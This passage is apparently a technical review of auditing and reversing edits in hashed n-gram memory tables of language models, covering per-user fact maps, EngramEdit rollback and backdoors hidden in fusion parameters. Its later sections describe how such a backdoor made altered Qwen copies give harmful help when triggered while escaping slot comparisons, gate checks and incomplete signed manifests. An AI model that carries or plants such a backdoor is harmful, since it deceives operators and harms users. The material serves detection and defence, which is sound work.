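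Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that testing a model's outputs can never establish that deleted information is gone. For any model, someone can build another that gives identical outputs but still holds the information in a hidden layer, connected to the output by weights of zero. In practice, when they edited one layer of a backdoored image classifier, the attack's success rate fell to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but the backdoor came back after one to ten further training steps. With an Engram table, the operator can check that the restored rows match the saved copy exactly, although this check would miss a change made outside the table.

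Old versions also take little storage. A map of 100 facts takes about 88 KB, compared with 14.2 MB for the LoRA adapter that Li trained for each user, so a thousand past versions of one user's map would fit in about 88 MB. If the operator removed a fact at the user's request, the operator also has to delete those versions.

### How far a write reaches

Li wrote 16 test facts into the trained models and compared the internal state at every position and layer before and after each write. The state did not change at all at positions other than the trigger. A LoRA adapter that had learned one of the same facts changed the state at every position and layer, and it also changed the state when the model read "The capital of France is".

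The gate rose from 0.02 to 0.99 at the trigger and stayed near 0.04 elsewhere. Li attributes the write's locality to the addresses rather than the gate, because the gate was just as closed at the trigger as elsewhere until the write opened it. The other positions didn't change because they read other rows.

The zeros apply to prompts that end at the trigger, as Li's did. In a longer text, later tokens can attend to the altered position, so a false name early in a reply may influence the rest of the conversation, even though the write itself has an exact location.

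Li measured the effect on unrelated text in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte (lower is better). The 1.22-billion-parameter model started at 0.730. Across 20 synthetic users, the override maps raised this by an average of 0.00005, while the per-user LoRA adapters raised it by an average of 1.784, more than tripling it. The rise from the maps probably comes from ordinary sentences that happen to contain the same two or three tokens as a trigger, or tokens that hash to one of the trigger's rows.

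The LoRA figure depends heavily on how Li trained the adapters. Another adapter in the same paper, which teaches the model to reason about facts in general, raised the loss by only 0.386. On larger instruction-tuned models, per-user adapters made indirect answers worse for at most 20% of users, against 85% on the small base model. A well-trained adapter may do much less damage than the headline comparison suggests, though it would still lack an address.

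### From a bad answer to its rows

Suppose a user is allergic to penicillin, but the assistant completes "I am allergic to" with "latex". An investigator hashes the words just before the mistake, "allergic to" and "am allergic to", and gets the 16 row numbers without running the model. (For simplicity, this counts each word as one token.) If those rows are in the user's override map, the investigator can look up in the write log when they changed and which data changed them. For a longer answer, the investigator would repeat the calculation for every token, because each has its own address.

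This remains manageable in a large model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads 24 rows per token at each of two layers, according to Chen and colleagues. It therefore reads at most 9,600 of about 770 million rows for a 200-token reply.

The row numbers show what the model read, but not which rows affected the answer. Chen and colleagues followed the row that one hash function selects for "a good". Its gate energy, a sum of squared gate values, was 57 times higher in its strongest reading, "key to a good holiday", than in its weakest, "there is a good and clear reason". Even without the top and bottom tenth of readings, the gate energy of this row, like that of a typical row, varied by a factor of about four at the later memory layer. The investigator still has to run the model to see which gates opened, and test a suspected row in several contexts before dismissing it.

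*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) uses a three-way comparison that would suit this case. Raeesi and Roed questioned a model that looks up facts in an external database, asking each question with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and the lookup switched off. On an Engram server, the equivalent test would run the model with the full override map, with the suspected rows removed, and with no map. If "latex" appears even without a map, the mistake comes from the shared model. If it disappears only when the whole map is gone, other rows in the map also produce it.

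### From a suspicious row to its phrase

A row number can't be traced back to a single phrase, because many phrases share each row. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash merges token variants, such as those that differ only in capitalization, leaving 99,092 distinct tokens that can form about 9.8 billion pairs. If its 48 tables are equally large, each has about 16 million rows. On average, about 600 possible pairs then share each row in a table for pairs, and about 60 million possible triples share each row in a table for triples. Most of these never occur in real text, but the row number can't be used to tell which ones do.

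Looking at the value may not help either, because when unrelated phrases train the same slot, its value can become what *TF-Engram* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls "an ambiguous mixture". An auditor who finds one odd row in a downloaded model therefore can't tell what would trigger it.

Several changed rows together reveal far more than one, at least in principle. An investigator with copies of the table from before and after a write could hash all 9.8 billion pairs, which is a modest job for a modern GPU, and keep only those for which all eight rows had changed. If the eight functions behave independently and a fraction c of the rows in each table has changed, the number of unrelated pairs that pass by chance is about

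$$99{,}092^2 \times c^8$$

With 1% of the rows changed, this is almost zero. With half of them changed, it is about 38 million. Once the investigator has the pair, finding the token before it takes at most 99,092 more tries. The search should therefore recover the triggers of a few targeted writes, but would be useless on a table that ordinary training has changed throughout. It also needs a clean earlier copy of the table, and it would miss a write that changed only some of the eight rows. These are calculations from the hash design, and the method still needs testing on a real model.

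An operator can avoid the search by recording the trigger phrase when making the write. Li's override maps contain only row numbers and values. Ma and colleagues' system gives each phrase its own entry, and Cai and colleagues' editing method stores every update under its exact token sequence, so both record the trigger phrase. Adding the phrase to Li's maps would take a few bytes per fact.

### One fact under several phrasings

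Since the address depends on wording, the model may retrieve a fact under one phrasing but not another. Li wrote four facts into the smallest model, each under a single phrasing, then tested each with four rewordings. The model ranked the stored answer first for 6 of the 16 rewordings.

| Stored phrasing | Rewording | Shared final words | Rank of the stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark Industries headquarters is in | The Stark headquarters is in | 3 | 1st |
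| My favorite spice is | My preferred spice is | 2 | 33rd |
| My favorite spice is | I love the spice | 0 | 1,400th |

The prompt "My preferred spice is" shares its last two words with the stored phrase but not its last three, so the model reads about half of the changed rows. This made the answer more likely than it was after "I love the spice", but the answer still did not rank first.

Li's remedy is to write the fact under every phrasing that users are likely to use. In a test with 16 facts and four rewordings of each, the model then gave the right answer 96.9% of the time, whereas systems that retrieve text notes scored 60% to 75%. This also makes a false fact harder to remove. Five phrasings can occupy up to 80 rows, and if the operator finds only four of the five, the false answer will still appear for the fifth. A log that links all the writes to the same source lets the operator find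 every phrasing. Without a log, the operator has to guess the phrasings, and will probably test the repair with the same guesses.

Removal can also miss part of a write when phrases overlap. If the false allergy was written under both "I am allergic to" and "Maya is allergic to", the two writes share the rows for "allergic to". Restoring every row used for "I am allergic to" would clear those shared rows, but the eight rows for "is allergic to" would keep their written values, so the false answer might weaken without disappearing.

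In their audit, Raeesi and Roed deleted each fact from the database together with all its known aliases, and checked that no equivalent entry was left. The model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of cases with the original database, and in 13.6% with a version to which they had added misleading paraphrases. Almost all of these answers came from similar entries that the lookup found. The model's own parameters supplied the answer in only 0.11% of cases. An Engram table does not search for similar entries, so these percentages don't apply to it, but overlapping phrases can make a deleted fact recoverable in a comparable way.

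### When two facts need the same row

Two writes with the same trigger change the same rows, and the later one takes precedence. Li stacked several sets of facts in one table to measure this effect. The model recalled 66% of one user's facts when they were alone in the table, and 64% after Li added two sets of company facts with different wording. When Li added a second user's facts, which used the same sentence templates, recall of the first user's facts fell to 8%.

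Collisions also complicate rollback in a shared table. Restoring a row's old value can erase a later legitimate write or revive an earlier harmful one. For example, suppose a harmful write changes a row from 0 to 5, and a legitimate write then changes it to 8. If the operator undoes the legitimate write by restoring the value saved just before it, the row returns to 5 and the harmful write is active again. The operator therefore has to check the row's later history before restoring it.

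Li's server avoids collisions between users by loading only one user's rows at a time. When all users' rows were loaded at once in a test, the model leaked an answer to 46% of the questions about other users' facts. With separate loading, the rate was 6.1%, which Li attributes to users who happened to have the same answer, such as the same favourite spice.

Removing a false fact from one user's map may be less exact than it looks. If Li optimizes each fact separately and no two facts share a row, deleting the false fact's rows leaves the map exactly as it would have been without that fact. With joint optimization, the other rows are trained alongside the false fact, so their values depend on it, and some rows may serve several facts. Deleting the false fact's rows then stops most or all of its effect, but leaves a map that training on the remaining facts would not have produced.

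The operator can still get an exact result by rebuilding the map from the remaining facts, if someone kept a list of them. Joint optimization took about 0.44 seconds per fact for a user with 100 facts, so rebuilding would take less than a minute. The same kind of replay takes much more compute for a whole model than for an 88 KB map.

### Reading a row's value

Once an investigator has found the right rows, one way to read what they contain is to calculate W_V e, the vector that the rows add to the model's state, and find the token whose output vector points in the most similar direction. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Li measured the cosine between W_V e and the correct answer's output vector in the largest model, and measured recall with 100 facts in a smaller one.

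| How Li chose the values | Cosine with the answer | Answers ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | 0.59 | 6% |
| Gradient steps, one fact at a time | 0.16 to 0.18 | 38% |
| Joint optimization | 0.16 to 0.18 | 68% |

Closed-form rows are the easiest to read but have the worst recall. They point fairly directly at the answer, and since the formula depends only on the answer, two phrasings of one fact get identical values, which would help an investigator find the copies. Optimized rows have better recall but lose this alignment with the answer. Optimization adjusts them to raise the probability of the answer relative to all other tokens, after the later layers have transformed what the rows add. In the largest model, the table is at layer 11 of 20, so there are many later layers.

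A cosine of 0.16 is larger than chance would usually produce, since two random directions in that model's 1,536-dimensional state would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A list of the tokens that best match W_V e might therefore include the answer, but it could easily include others that match just as well. In Li's measurements, the actual change at the trigger had a cosine of 0.999 with W_V e, so an investigator can calculate what a row adds almost perfectly. The measurements don't provide a way to calculate how the rest of the model will process that addition. The reliable test is to run the trigger phrase with and without the row, which again requires knowing the phrase.

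### Facts and conduct

Li's system retrieves stored facts by their wording and usually fails to combine them. Li stored 63 pairs of linked facts, such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", and asked questions that needed both, such as where the user's doctor works. The model recalled the individual facts 99.2% of the time. It answered the questions that needed both facts correctly 90.6% of the time when they happened to end in the same words as the second stored fact, but only 12.9% of the time when it had to combine the facts.

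This affects how much harm a single row can do. A row can easily store a false allergy or a wrong phone number, because the harm lies in one answer to a predictable phrase. A harmful disposition, such as a habit of writing insecure code or flattering users, has to appear in response to inputs that share no particular wording. Li's experiments didn't include any dispositions, so they demonstrate exact removal only for facts. Fogel and colleagues' backdoor shows that a model's memory can also carry triggered misbehaviour, but a trigger is also a fixed piece of text.

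The original Engram model also seems to use its tables mainly for facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched the tables off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They caution that switching off a component the model was trained with may be disruptive in itself, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact percentages.

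To improve the model's weak reasoning, Li adds a general reasoning adapter, a LoRA that all users share. With it, the model answered 44% of indirect questions correctly, up from 23%. Li trained the adapter on other users' data, so once the operator removes a false fact from a user's map, the adapter can no longer draw conclusions from it. But if the adapter itself learned a harmful behavior, it would affect every user. The operator couldn't locate that behavior by computing row numbers, and would have to replace or retrain the adapter.

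## EngramEdit and slots shared by several edits

Li's server keeps users' facts apart by loading only one user's rows at a time. A correction meant for every user, such as the name of a new head of government, has to go into a shared table, where it may overlap with other corrections. Cai and colleagues designed EngramEdit for such a table. It handles overlaps by calculating the changes for a whole batch of facts together, which makes the edits work well but makes a single edit harder to remove.

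### From a new fact to a set of changes

Cai and colleagues tested EngramEdit on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram tables. Its n-grams are two, three and four tokens long, and the model averages what it retrieves with the token's own vector. The model has no gate, so changes to different n-grams add up. EngramEdit treats everything retrieved for one n-gram as a single vector, the n-gram's *embedding*.

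One of the test edits changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. EngramEdit first prompts the model for four rewordings of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", with instructions to vary the words just before the name. EngramEdit acts at the last token of the name, and the embeddings the model reads there depend on the preceding words. If each word is one token, these are the embeddings for "Danielle Darrieux", "of Danielle Darrieux" and "tongue of Danielle Darrieux".

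The next step is to find a vector δ that, when added to the memory's output at that token, makes "English" the likely answer in all five wordings. Gradient descent adjusts δ while the model stays fixed. A penalty discourages any δ that changes how the model completes "Danielle Darrieux is a". The memory's current output plus δ is the *target representation*.

EngramEdit then lists which n-grams each wording uses and solves for all the embedding changes in the batch at once:

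$$U = (A^{\top}A + \Lambda)^{-1}A^{\top}B$$

- A has one row for each wording and one column for each n-gram. An entry is 1 if the wording uses the n-gram and 0 if it doesn't.
- B has one row for each wording, containing the δ for its fact.
- Λ is a diagonal matrix of penalties, one for each n-gram.
- U is the answer, with one row for each n-gram, containing the change to its embedding.

This U minimises the squared gap between AU (the changes the wordings get) and B (the changes they need), plus each embedding's squared change multiplied by its penalty. Each off-diagonal entry of AᵀA counts the wordings that use a given pair of n-grams, and these entries make the edits depend on each other. Cai and colleagues prove that if two groups of edits share no n-grams, either directly or through a chain of other edits, solving them separately gives the same result as solving them together.

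The penalties are higher for short n-grams and for those that are common in Wikipedia. With Cai and colleagues' settings, the penalty is 0.86 for the most common two-token sequences and 0.06 for a four-token sequence that doesn't appear in Wikipedia. If one wording contained both sequences and no other wording contained either, the four-token sequence would receive about 14 times as much of the change.

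### Results as edits accumulate

The main experiment made 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a benchmark of invented facts, in batches of 100. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, which is a weaker test than requiring the model to produce the new answer. For unrelated facts, the original answer must have the higher probability.

| | Edited prompts (efficacy) | Unseen rewordings (generalization) | Unrelated facts (specificity) |
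|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
| EngramEdit without generated rewordings | 99.5% | 75.0% | 85.6% |
| Ordinary training of the n-gram embeddings at the subject | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |

The model could also use the new facts to answer other questions. When it wrote out its steps, it answered 36.9% of the two-step questions that depended on edited facts, compared with 12.6% for the next best method. A false edit can therefore affect other answers, so an operator who removes one should test those answers too.

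As the edits accumulated to 5,000, the earlier ones kept working. The average score on six general language tasks stayed above 96% of its original level, although the model got noticeably worse at recognising paraphrases.

Overlap was rare but accounted for nearly all the failures. After 5,000 edits, only 285 of the 22,778 changed n-grams served more than one fact. Edits failed for 48 of the 433 facts that used these shared n-grams (about 11%), but for only one of the other 4,567 facts (0.02%).

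Side effects can also appear in questions about subjects other than the edited one. After the first 2,000 edits, the model gave wrong answers to 567 unrelated questions that it had previously answered correctly. About 80% of these questions used embeddings that had been changed only for edits other than the one paired with the question in the benchmark. An auditor who starts from such an error should look up every changed n-gram in the question, not just edits on the same subject.

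### Removing one of two overlapping edits

Deleting the changes made for one fact undoes the edit to that fact. Cai and colleagues switched off these changes, which involved an average of 4.7 embeddings per fact. Of the prompts on which the edit had succeeded, only 11% still favoured the new answer, roughly the share that had favoured it before any editing. Cai and colleagues did not measure how this affects other edits that use the same embeddings.

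A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose edits 1 and 2 each have one private embedding and also share a third. Let every vector be a single number, let both edits need a change of 1, and set all penalties to 1. Then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad U=\begin{pmatrix}0.25\\0.25\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Each edit reaches 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. It falls short of 1 because the penalties hold the changes down. An operator who wants to remove edit 1 has several options:

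| Action | Change at edit 1's prompt | Change at edit 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Delete edit 1's private change | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Delete the shared change as well | 0 | 0.25 |
| Solve again without edit 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Solve again, with a target of 0 for edit 1's prompt | 0.125 | 0.625 |

Deleting only the private change leaves two thirds of edit 1's effect. Deleting the shared change as well removes all of edit 1's effect, but also most of edit 2's. Solving again without edit 1 gives the table that would exist if nobody had made that edit. Edit 1's prompt still changes by a third, a side effect that edit 2 would have had on its own.

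If that side effect is unacceptable, the operator can keep edit 1's prompt in the calculation with a target of 0. This brings the prompt closer to its original state and weakens edit 2 slightly. The resulting table differs from the one edit 2 alone would have produced, so the operator has to decide whether restoring the prompt or reproducing that table matters more.

Comparing the table before and after editing would not reveal how much of the shared change belongs to each edit, and might not even reveal that the edits share an embedding. If edit 2 needed a change of −1 instead of 1, the private embeddings would change by 0.5 and −0.5, and the shared embedding would not change because the two edits cancel out there. Solving again without edit 1 would change the shared embedding by −0.33. Private embeddings can also mislead an auditor, because the change to one edit's private embedding depends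 on the other edit. If edit 2 needed a change of 2, edit 1's private change would be 0.125 instead of 0.25, although edit 2 never uses that embedding.

Comparing two versions of a slot therefore does not show which edit caused the change. As with Li's jointly optimized maps, removing some edits cleanly while keeping others requires solving again, in this case from the stored edit requests with their rewordings, targets and penalties. EngramEdit's storage isn't enough, since it keeps only one running total per n-gram. Deleting all the totals restores the original model exactly, because the method never alters the original tables, but deleting one total removes every edit's contribution to that n-gram.

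The new calculation can be small because it only has to include edits that share embeddings with the harmful one, directly or through a chain of other edits. At about 4.6 n-grams per fact, even a full batch of 100 edits involves fewer than 500 unknown vectors.

Later batches complicate the rollback because EngramEdit computes their targets on the model that earlier batches have changed. Suppose edit 1 comes first and adds a third to each of its two embeddings. Edit 2's prompt has then already moved by a third, so it needs only two thirds more, and the method adds 2/9 to each of edit 2's embeddings. If the operator later subtracts edit 1's logged changes, edit 2 is left at 4/9, although it would have reached 2/3 alone. Successive gradient steps leave a similar error. To avoid it, the operator has to recompute the later edits that depended on edit 1. These can include edits that changed none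 of the same embeddings, if their prompts contained one of edit 1's n-grams.

### Why useful edits overlap

Deletion would probably come close to a clean rollback for most facts in the CounterFact experiment, since 91% of them shared no changed embeddings with another edit. Overlap may be much more common in ordinary use, because operators will often correct several facts about the same person or product. For example, a correction to the birthplace of Danielle Darrieux would share the sequences "Danielle Darrieux" and "of Danielle Darrieux" with the edit to her mother tongue, and only the four-token sequences would differ.

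Dense weights have a similar problem. MEMIT, which writes batches of facts into a model's feed-forward layers, derives each fact's "key" from the fact's subject. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) found that MEMIT's success rate falls when a batch contains several facts about one subject, because the same key then has to produce different values.

An operator could reduce overlap by allowing changes only to long, specific n-grams. Cai and colleagues tried this on CounterFact:

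| Length of the n-grams changed | Edited prompts | Unseen rewordings | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens | 68.9% | 57.8% | 87.4% |
| Three tokens | 90.3% | 83.2% | 86.6% |
| Two tokens | 98.3% | 96.4% | 84.5% |
| Two to four tokens | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
| One to four tokens | 99.0% | 96.0% | 74.6% |

An edit applies to new wordings through two-token sequences, because many wordings contain them. For the same reason, other edits and unrelated questions are more likely to use them. An edit limited to four-token sequences would have a clearer boundary and be easier to remove, but it would often fail.

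Raising the penalty on the shared embedding in the example from 1 to 4 reduces its change from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises each private change to 0.4. Both edits then reach 0.6 instead of 0.75, but deleting edit 1's private change leaves only 0.2 at its prompt and doesn't affect edit 2. Cai and colleagues chose their penalties to protect unrelated facts, but the same penalties should also reduce how much of an edit remains after rollback.

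All of this arithmetic assumes that changes add together, as they do in LongCat. In a table with gates, changing an embedding also changes how strongly the model uses it. Cai and colleagues derived a version of their method for gated tables but tested only the additive version.

### Evidence from other shared parameters

No published experiment appears to have removed one edit from an n-gram table and measured the effect on overlapping edits. In the closest test, reported in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits to the dense weights of each of several models and then tried to reverse one or 50 of them. They knew which facts to reverse but didn't have the original model or a record of the edits. Their method splits the edited weight matrix into components and learns which entries of the largest components to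 shrink.

The results depended heavily on how the edits were made. After 50 reversals in a GPT-2 model with edits in a single layer, predictions for 96% of the reversed facts matched the original model's, and predictions for 74% of the remaining edits were unchanged. With MEMIT edits across several layers of Llama 3, the figures were 59% and 55%.

Reversing a single edit was usually easier, but in GPT-J, with edits from a multi-layer method called AlphaEdit, reversing one CounterFact edit changed the predictions for about 44% of the other 99 edits. Editing that fact back towards its old answer changed fewer than 1%, though neither approach reliably restored the original predictions. When Jiang and colleagues reversed 50 facts from another benchmark, ZsRE, their method often damaged the remaining edits less than editing the facts back did. An operator who had stored the edit requests would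 not face these conditions.

Some edits may be easier to remove together than one at a time. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that one sparse mask, trained on a small set of edits, also reversed 70% of edits it had not been trained on. This suggests that the edits rely on a common mechanism. Targeting that mechanism is useful for restoring a whole model but not for picking out one harmful fact.

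The order of removals can also affect the result. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, removed facts one after another from the dense weights of three small models. That paper uses "engrams" to mean memory traces in ordinary weights, not hashed tables. Removing facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in opposite orders produced models that differed by 81% to 100% of the size of the combined edit. For the Eiffel Tower and the programming language Python, the difference was 47% to 68%. In two of the models, the erased Eiffel Tower fact partly returned after later removals. Within one EngramEdit batch, solving again from the stored requests and targets avoids this dependence on order, because the formula depends only on which edits remain.

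*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) avoids sharing by giving each edit its own frozen adapter. The model uses an adapter only when its internal state for an input closely matches a stored key, and deleting the key disables the edit. In a demonstration with five questions, deleting four keys restored the four original answers and left the fifth edit working. The separation has a drawback similar to that of four-token sequences, because an input must be within a distance of 0.01 of the key, and a rewording outside that range gets the old answer.

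## Changed behaviour with an unchanged memory table

The audits described so far look for harmful writes in slots. But a slot affects the model only through the fusion parameters, the shared weights that connect the table to the rest of the model. Fogel and colleagues showed that someone with access to these weights can put a working backdoor in them without changing any slot.

### Backdoors in the fusion parameters

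The first test model had only 14.2 million parameters, with an Engram memory in each of its four layers. It sorted sequences of tokens into five classes, and the backdoor was meant to make it choose a particular wrong class whenever the trigger was present. With every table entry frozen, changes to the fusion parameters alone made the model choose that class on 90.3% of inputs containing the trigger, averaged over three runs. On matching inputs without the trigger, it chose that class 0.4% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 98.5%.

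Fogel and colleagues then altered two copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, changing only the 32.8 million fusion parameters (0.019% of the model) and leaving the memory table unchanged. They tested each copy on a different set of harmful requests. The figures below are the shares of requests for which the model gave real harmful help.

| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
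|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Ordinary tests would probably have missed the change. Without the trigger, the altered copies were no more harmful than the original. The AdvBench copy also answered 84 of 100 everyday factual questions correctly and the original answered 87, a difference that could be due to chance.

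A comparison of slots would have shown nothing, because every row was identical. Access counts would have been the same too, since the same text still reads the same rows. What changed was the use the model made of them. If a phrase retrieves the rows e, and primes mark the altered gate and projection, the memory's contribution changes (leaving aside the smoothing step) by

$$\alpha' W'_V e - \alpha W_V e$$

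This difference can be large for one phrase and close to zero for most others, even though all phrases share the same W_V.

In another version of the small model, Fogel and colleagues changed 72 rows as well as the fusion parameters, and the backdoor worked 96.6% of the time. A slot comparison would have found those 72 rows. Searching for rarely read slots would have been less useful, because 42% of ordinary inputs read at least one of the 72 and the model still handled nearly all such inputs correctly. When they changed only the 72 rows, in a single exploratory run, the backdoor worked about 30% of the time. In this model, an audit limited to slots would have covered only the less effective of the two sets of changes.

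### Testing whether the memory is responsible

Isolation helps considerably once an operator has an input that produces the harmful behaviour. Fogel and colleagues took the version with 72 altered rows, left the trigger in the input, and changed one step of the memory's operation at a time.

| Change to the memory | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 96.60% |
| Read the rows that a matching input without the trigger would read | 0.13% |
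| Read the same rows, but with values from a clean copy | 0.15% |
| Close the gates at the trigger | 0.32% |
| Use a clean copy's memory output around the trigger | 0.08% |

The *clean-value test* checks whether the harmful behaviour depends on altered rows. The model looks up the same row numbers as before, but the values come from a clean copy of the table. If the harmful answer disappears, at least some of those rows contributed to it. The test requires an input that triggers the behaviour and a clean copy of the table.

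The *closed-gate test* sets the gate to zero at the suspicious words, so nothing from the table enters the model's state there. If the harmful answer persists, the cause is probably in the dense weights. The test needs a triggering input but no clean copy, although a clean copy helps interpret the result. Closing the gates also removes legitimate memories, so the operator should check that the right answer has come back, not just that the wrong one has gone.

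If an attacker changed only the fusion parameters, the retrieved values are already clean, so replacing them in the clean-value test has no effect. An operator might then wrongly conclude that the memory is not causing the changed behaviour. Closing the gates should still work as a test, because everything from the table has to pass through them. Replacing the whole memory output with a clean copy's output should also work. These are inferences from the design, since Fogel and colleagues ran the tests only on the small model with altered rows, not on the fusion-only version or on Qwen.

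In further substitutions, replacing the memory output at the first of the four layers cut success to 0.12%, while replacing it at any other single layer left success above 94%. The projection appeared to carry most of the harmful content, because combining clean gates with the altered projected values preserved 95.1% of harmful answers, while combining altered gates with clean projected values preserved only 8.9%.

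The gate values were little help in detecting the backdoor. The average value at the trigger was about 0.57 in the clean model. In the altered models, it was 0.68 in one run and 0.52 and 0.55 in the other two. An auditor looking for wide-open gates, like the one in Li's experiment that opened almost fully at the trigger, would have missed this backdoor.

### Removing the effect

In the small model, restoring either the clean table or the clean fusion parameters disabled the backdoor that used both. The backdoor then worked 0.10% of the time with the clean table and 0.85% of the time with the clean fusion parameters. For the altered Qwen copies, putting back the original fusion parameters would restore the original model exactly. A saved copy of those parameters would take about 66 MB at two bytes per number.

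Closing all the gates would also disable such a backdoor, but it is a poor long-term remedy because the model would lose much of its factual knowledge, as Cheng and colleagues' model did when they switched off its tables.

Restoring the projection can make the model lose facts it learned after the attack. Suppose the projection is a single number, and an attacker raises it from 1 to 1.5. An operator then stores a legitimate fact that needs a contribution of 3, so the learning process writes a row value of 2. When the operator restores the projection to 1, that row contributes only 2, and the model may no longer recall the fact. The operator would have to write the fact again, with a row value of 3. Facts stored before the attack would return to normal.

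Even so, removal is simpler in a gated memory than it can be in dense weights, because the memory has a single route into the rest of the model, and an operator can close that route and see what changes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared suspect models with a trusted reference copy and looked for words on which the weight changes acted unusually strongly. The top-ranked word fragment belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, although an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. But when Khilar restored every weight the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise found that, in models with dense backdoors, the features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the response.

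### Finding a triggering input

All of these tests require someone to have seen the harmful behaviour and kept the prompt. Without that prompt, the operator has to search for a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then ranks the fragments as possible triggers. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which makes the search easier. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that switches off refusals and allows many different harmful answers would probably be harder to find.

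Sampling text from a suspect model is a weak detection method on its own. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The output did stand out in a comparison of the suspect's internal activity with another model's, so a second copy is useful here too.

### What a signed manifest covers

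An operator with a trustworthy record of the original files can detect tampering without knowing the trigger. The record relies on a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Unlike the hashes that select Engram rows, which often collide, a cryptographic hash is designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. A *signed manifest* lists the fingerprints of a model's files and carries a digital signature that anyone can check but that can only be produced with the publisher's secret key.

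*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a standard format for such manifests. A single manifest can list weights, configuration files and tokenizers, with one signature covering them all. NVIDIA uses the format to sign the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue.

Fogel and colleagues built a similar check that runs before a model loads. It recalculates every fingerprint and rejects the model if a file is missing, added or changed. On the full Qwen model, it accepted the original and rejected the altered version, identifying exactly the six arrays of fusion parameters that had changed. With a manifest that covered only the table, the check would have accepted both. If a developer distributes the memory separately, the manifest also has to specify the matching version of the rest of the model, because rows are meaningful only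 with the fusion parameters they were trained with.

In practice, many manifests are incomplete. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign only some of a model's files, and that signatures over a complete release are rare on open model hubs. Many users also run *quantized* copies, which store the weights in fewer bits and usually come from someone other than the original developer. The developer's signature does not cover these copies. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories in GGUF, a common file format for running models locally, and none recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the file exactly. The obstacle is mainly missing records. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit after supplying two undisclosed details.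 Fogel and colleagues ran their altered Qwen models from GGUF files, so the same problem applies to this kind of backdoor.

Even a complete manifest cannot reveal that a model was already harmful when its publisher signed it. A valid signature shows which key signed the files and that they have not changed since. If the training data was poisoned, or an attacker controlled the publisher's build system, the harmful weights still receive a valid signature. Liu and Tsai's method has the same limit, because an untampered conversion of a malicious original reproduces perfectly.

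The check also applies only at the moment it runs. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes keeping the n-gram tables in the host computer's memory, outside the accelerator, and fetching rows as needed. If someone altered a table there after loading, the operator would not notice until the next check.

### Hashes in a model that keeps learning

A backdoor like this one comes from someone who alters a finished file and passes it on. A model can also learn something harmful through the normal update process, without anyone tampering with the file. If a poisoned document teaches a model that a dangerous medicine is safe, the usual training code writes the false claim to memory, the write log records it, and the operator may sign the result with their key.

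A fixed hash cannot distinguish that write from a legitimate one, because every write changes the table's hash. It can still detect changes to the parts that should never change. Li's per-user memory and EngramEdit both leave the fusion parameters unchanged, so an operator using either method can keep a fixed hash of those parameters and of the dense weights. Any mismatch would mean tampering or a bug. The fusion parameters would therefore be among the easiest parts of the model to check, unless the learning method trains them too.

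For the table, the operator could chain the log entries together:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\ \text{entry}_t)$$

Here H is a cryptographic hash, and each fingerprint h depends on the new entry and on the previous fingerprint. If the operator keeps the latest fingerprint somewhere safe, nobody can alter or remove an earlier entry without being detected. Replaying the logged changes should then reproduce the current table. This check would expose an edit made outside the update process, but it would not catch a false fact learned from a poisoned document.

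The two threats can overlap. Fogel and colleagues warn that an attacker could take over the routine write path in systems that refresh their memory tables automatically. The log would then contain an entry for the harmful write, but the entry might not match its supposed training data. An operator who can rerun training exactly could recompute the write from that data and compare the result with the stored rows.

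A model's hash can also still match after the running model has changed. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked with models whose weights are stored as 4-bit codes. Each code stands for a small range of values, and their method moves the weights only within those ranges, so converting them back to 4 bits gives the released codes again. The update is a separate file that the operator can subtract. Liu and colleagues say they do not claim that safety checks on the released model carry over to the updated one. A manifest for such a system therefore has to include both the release and the update file.

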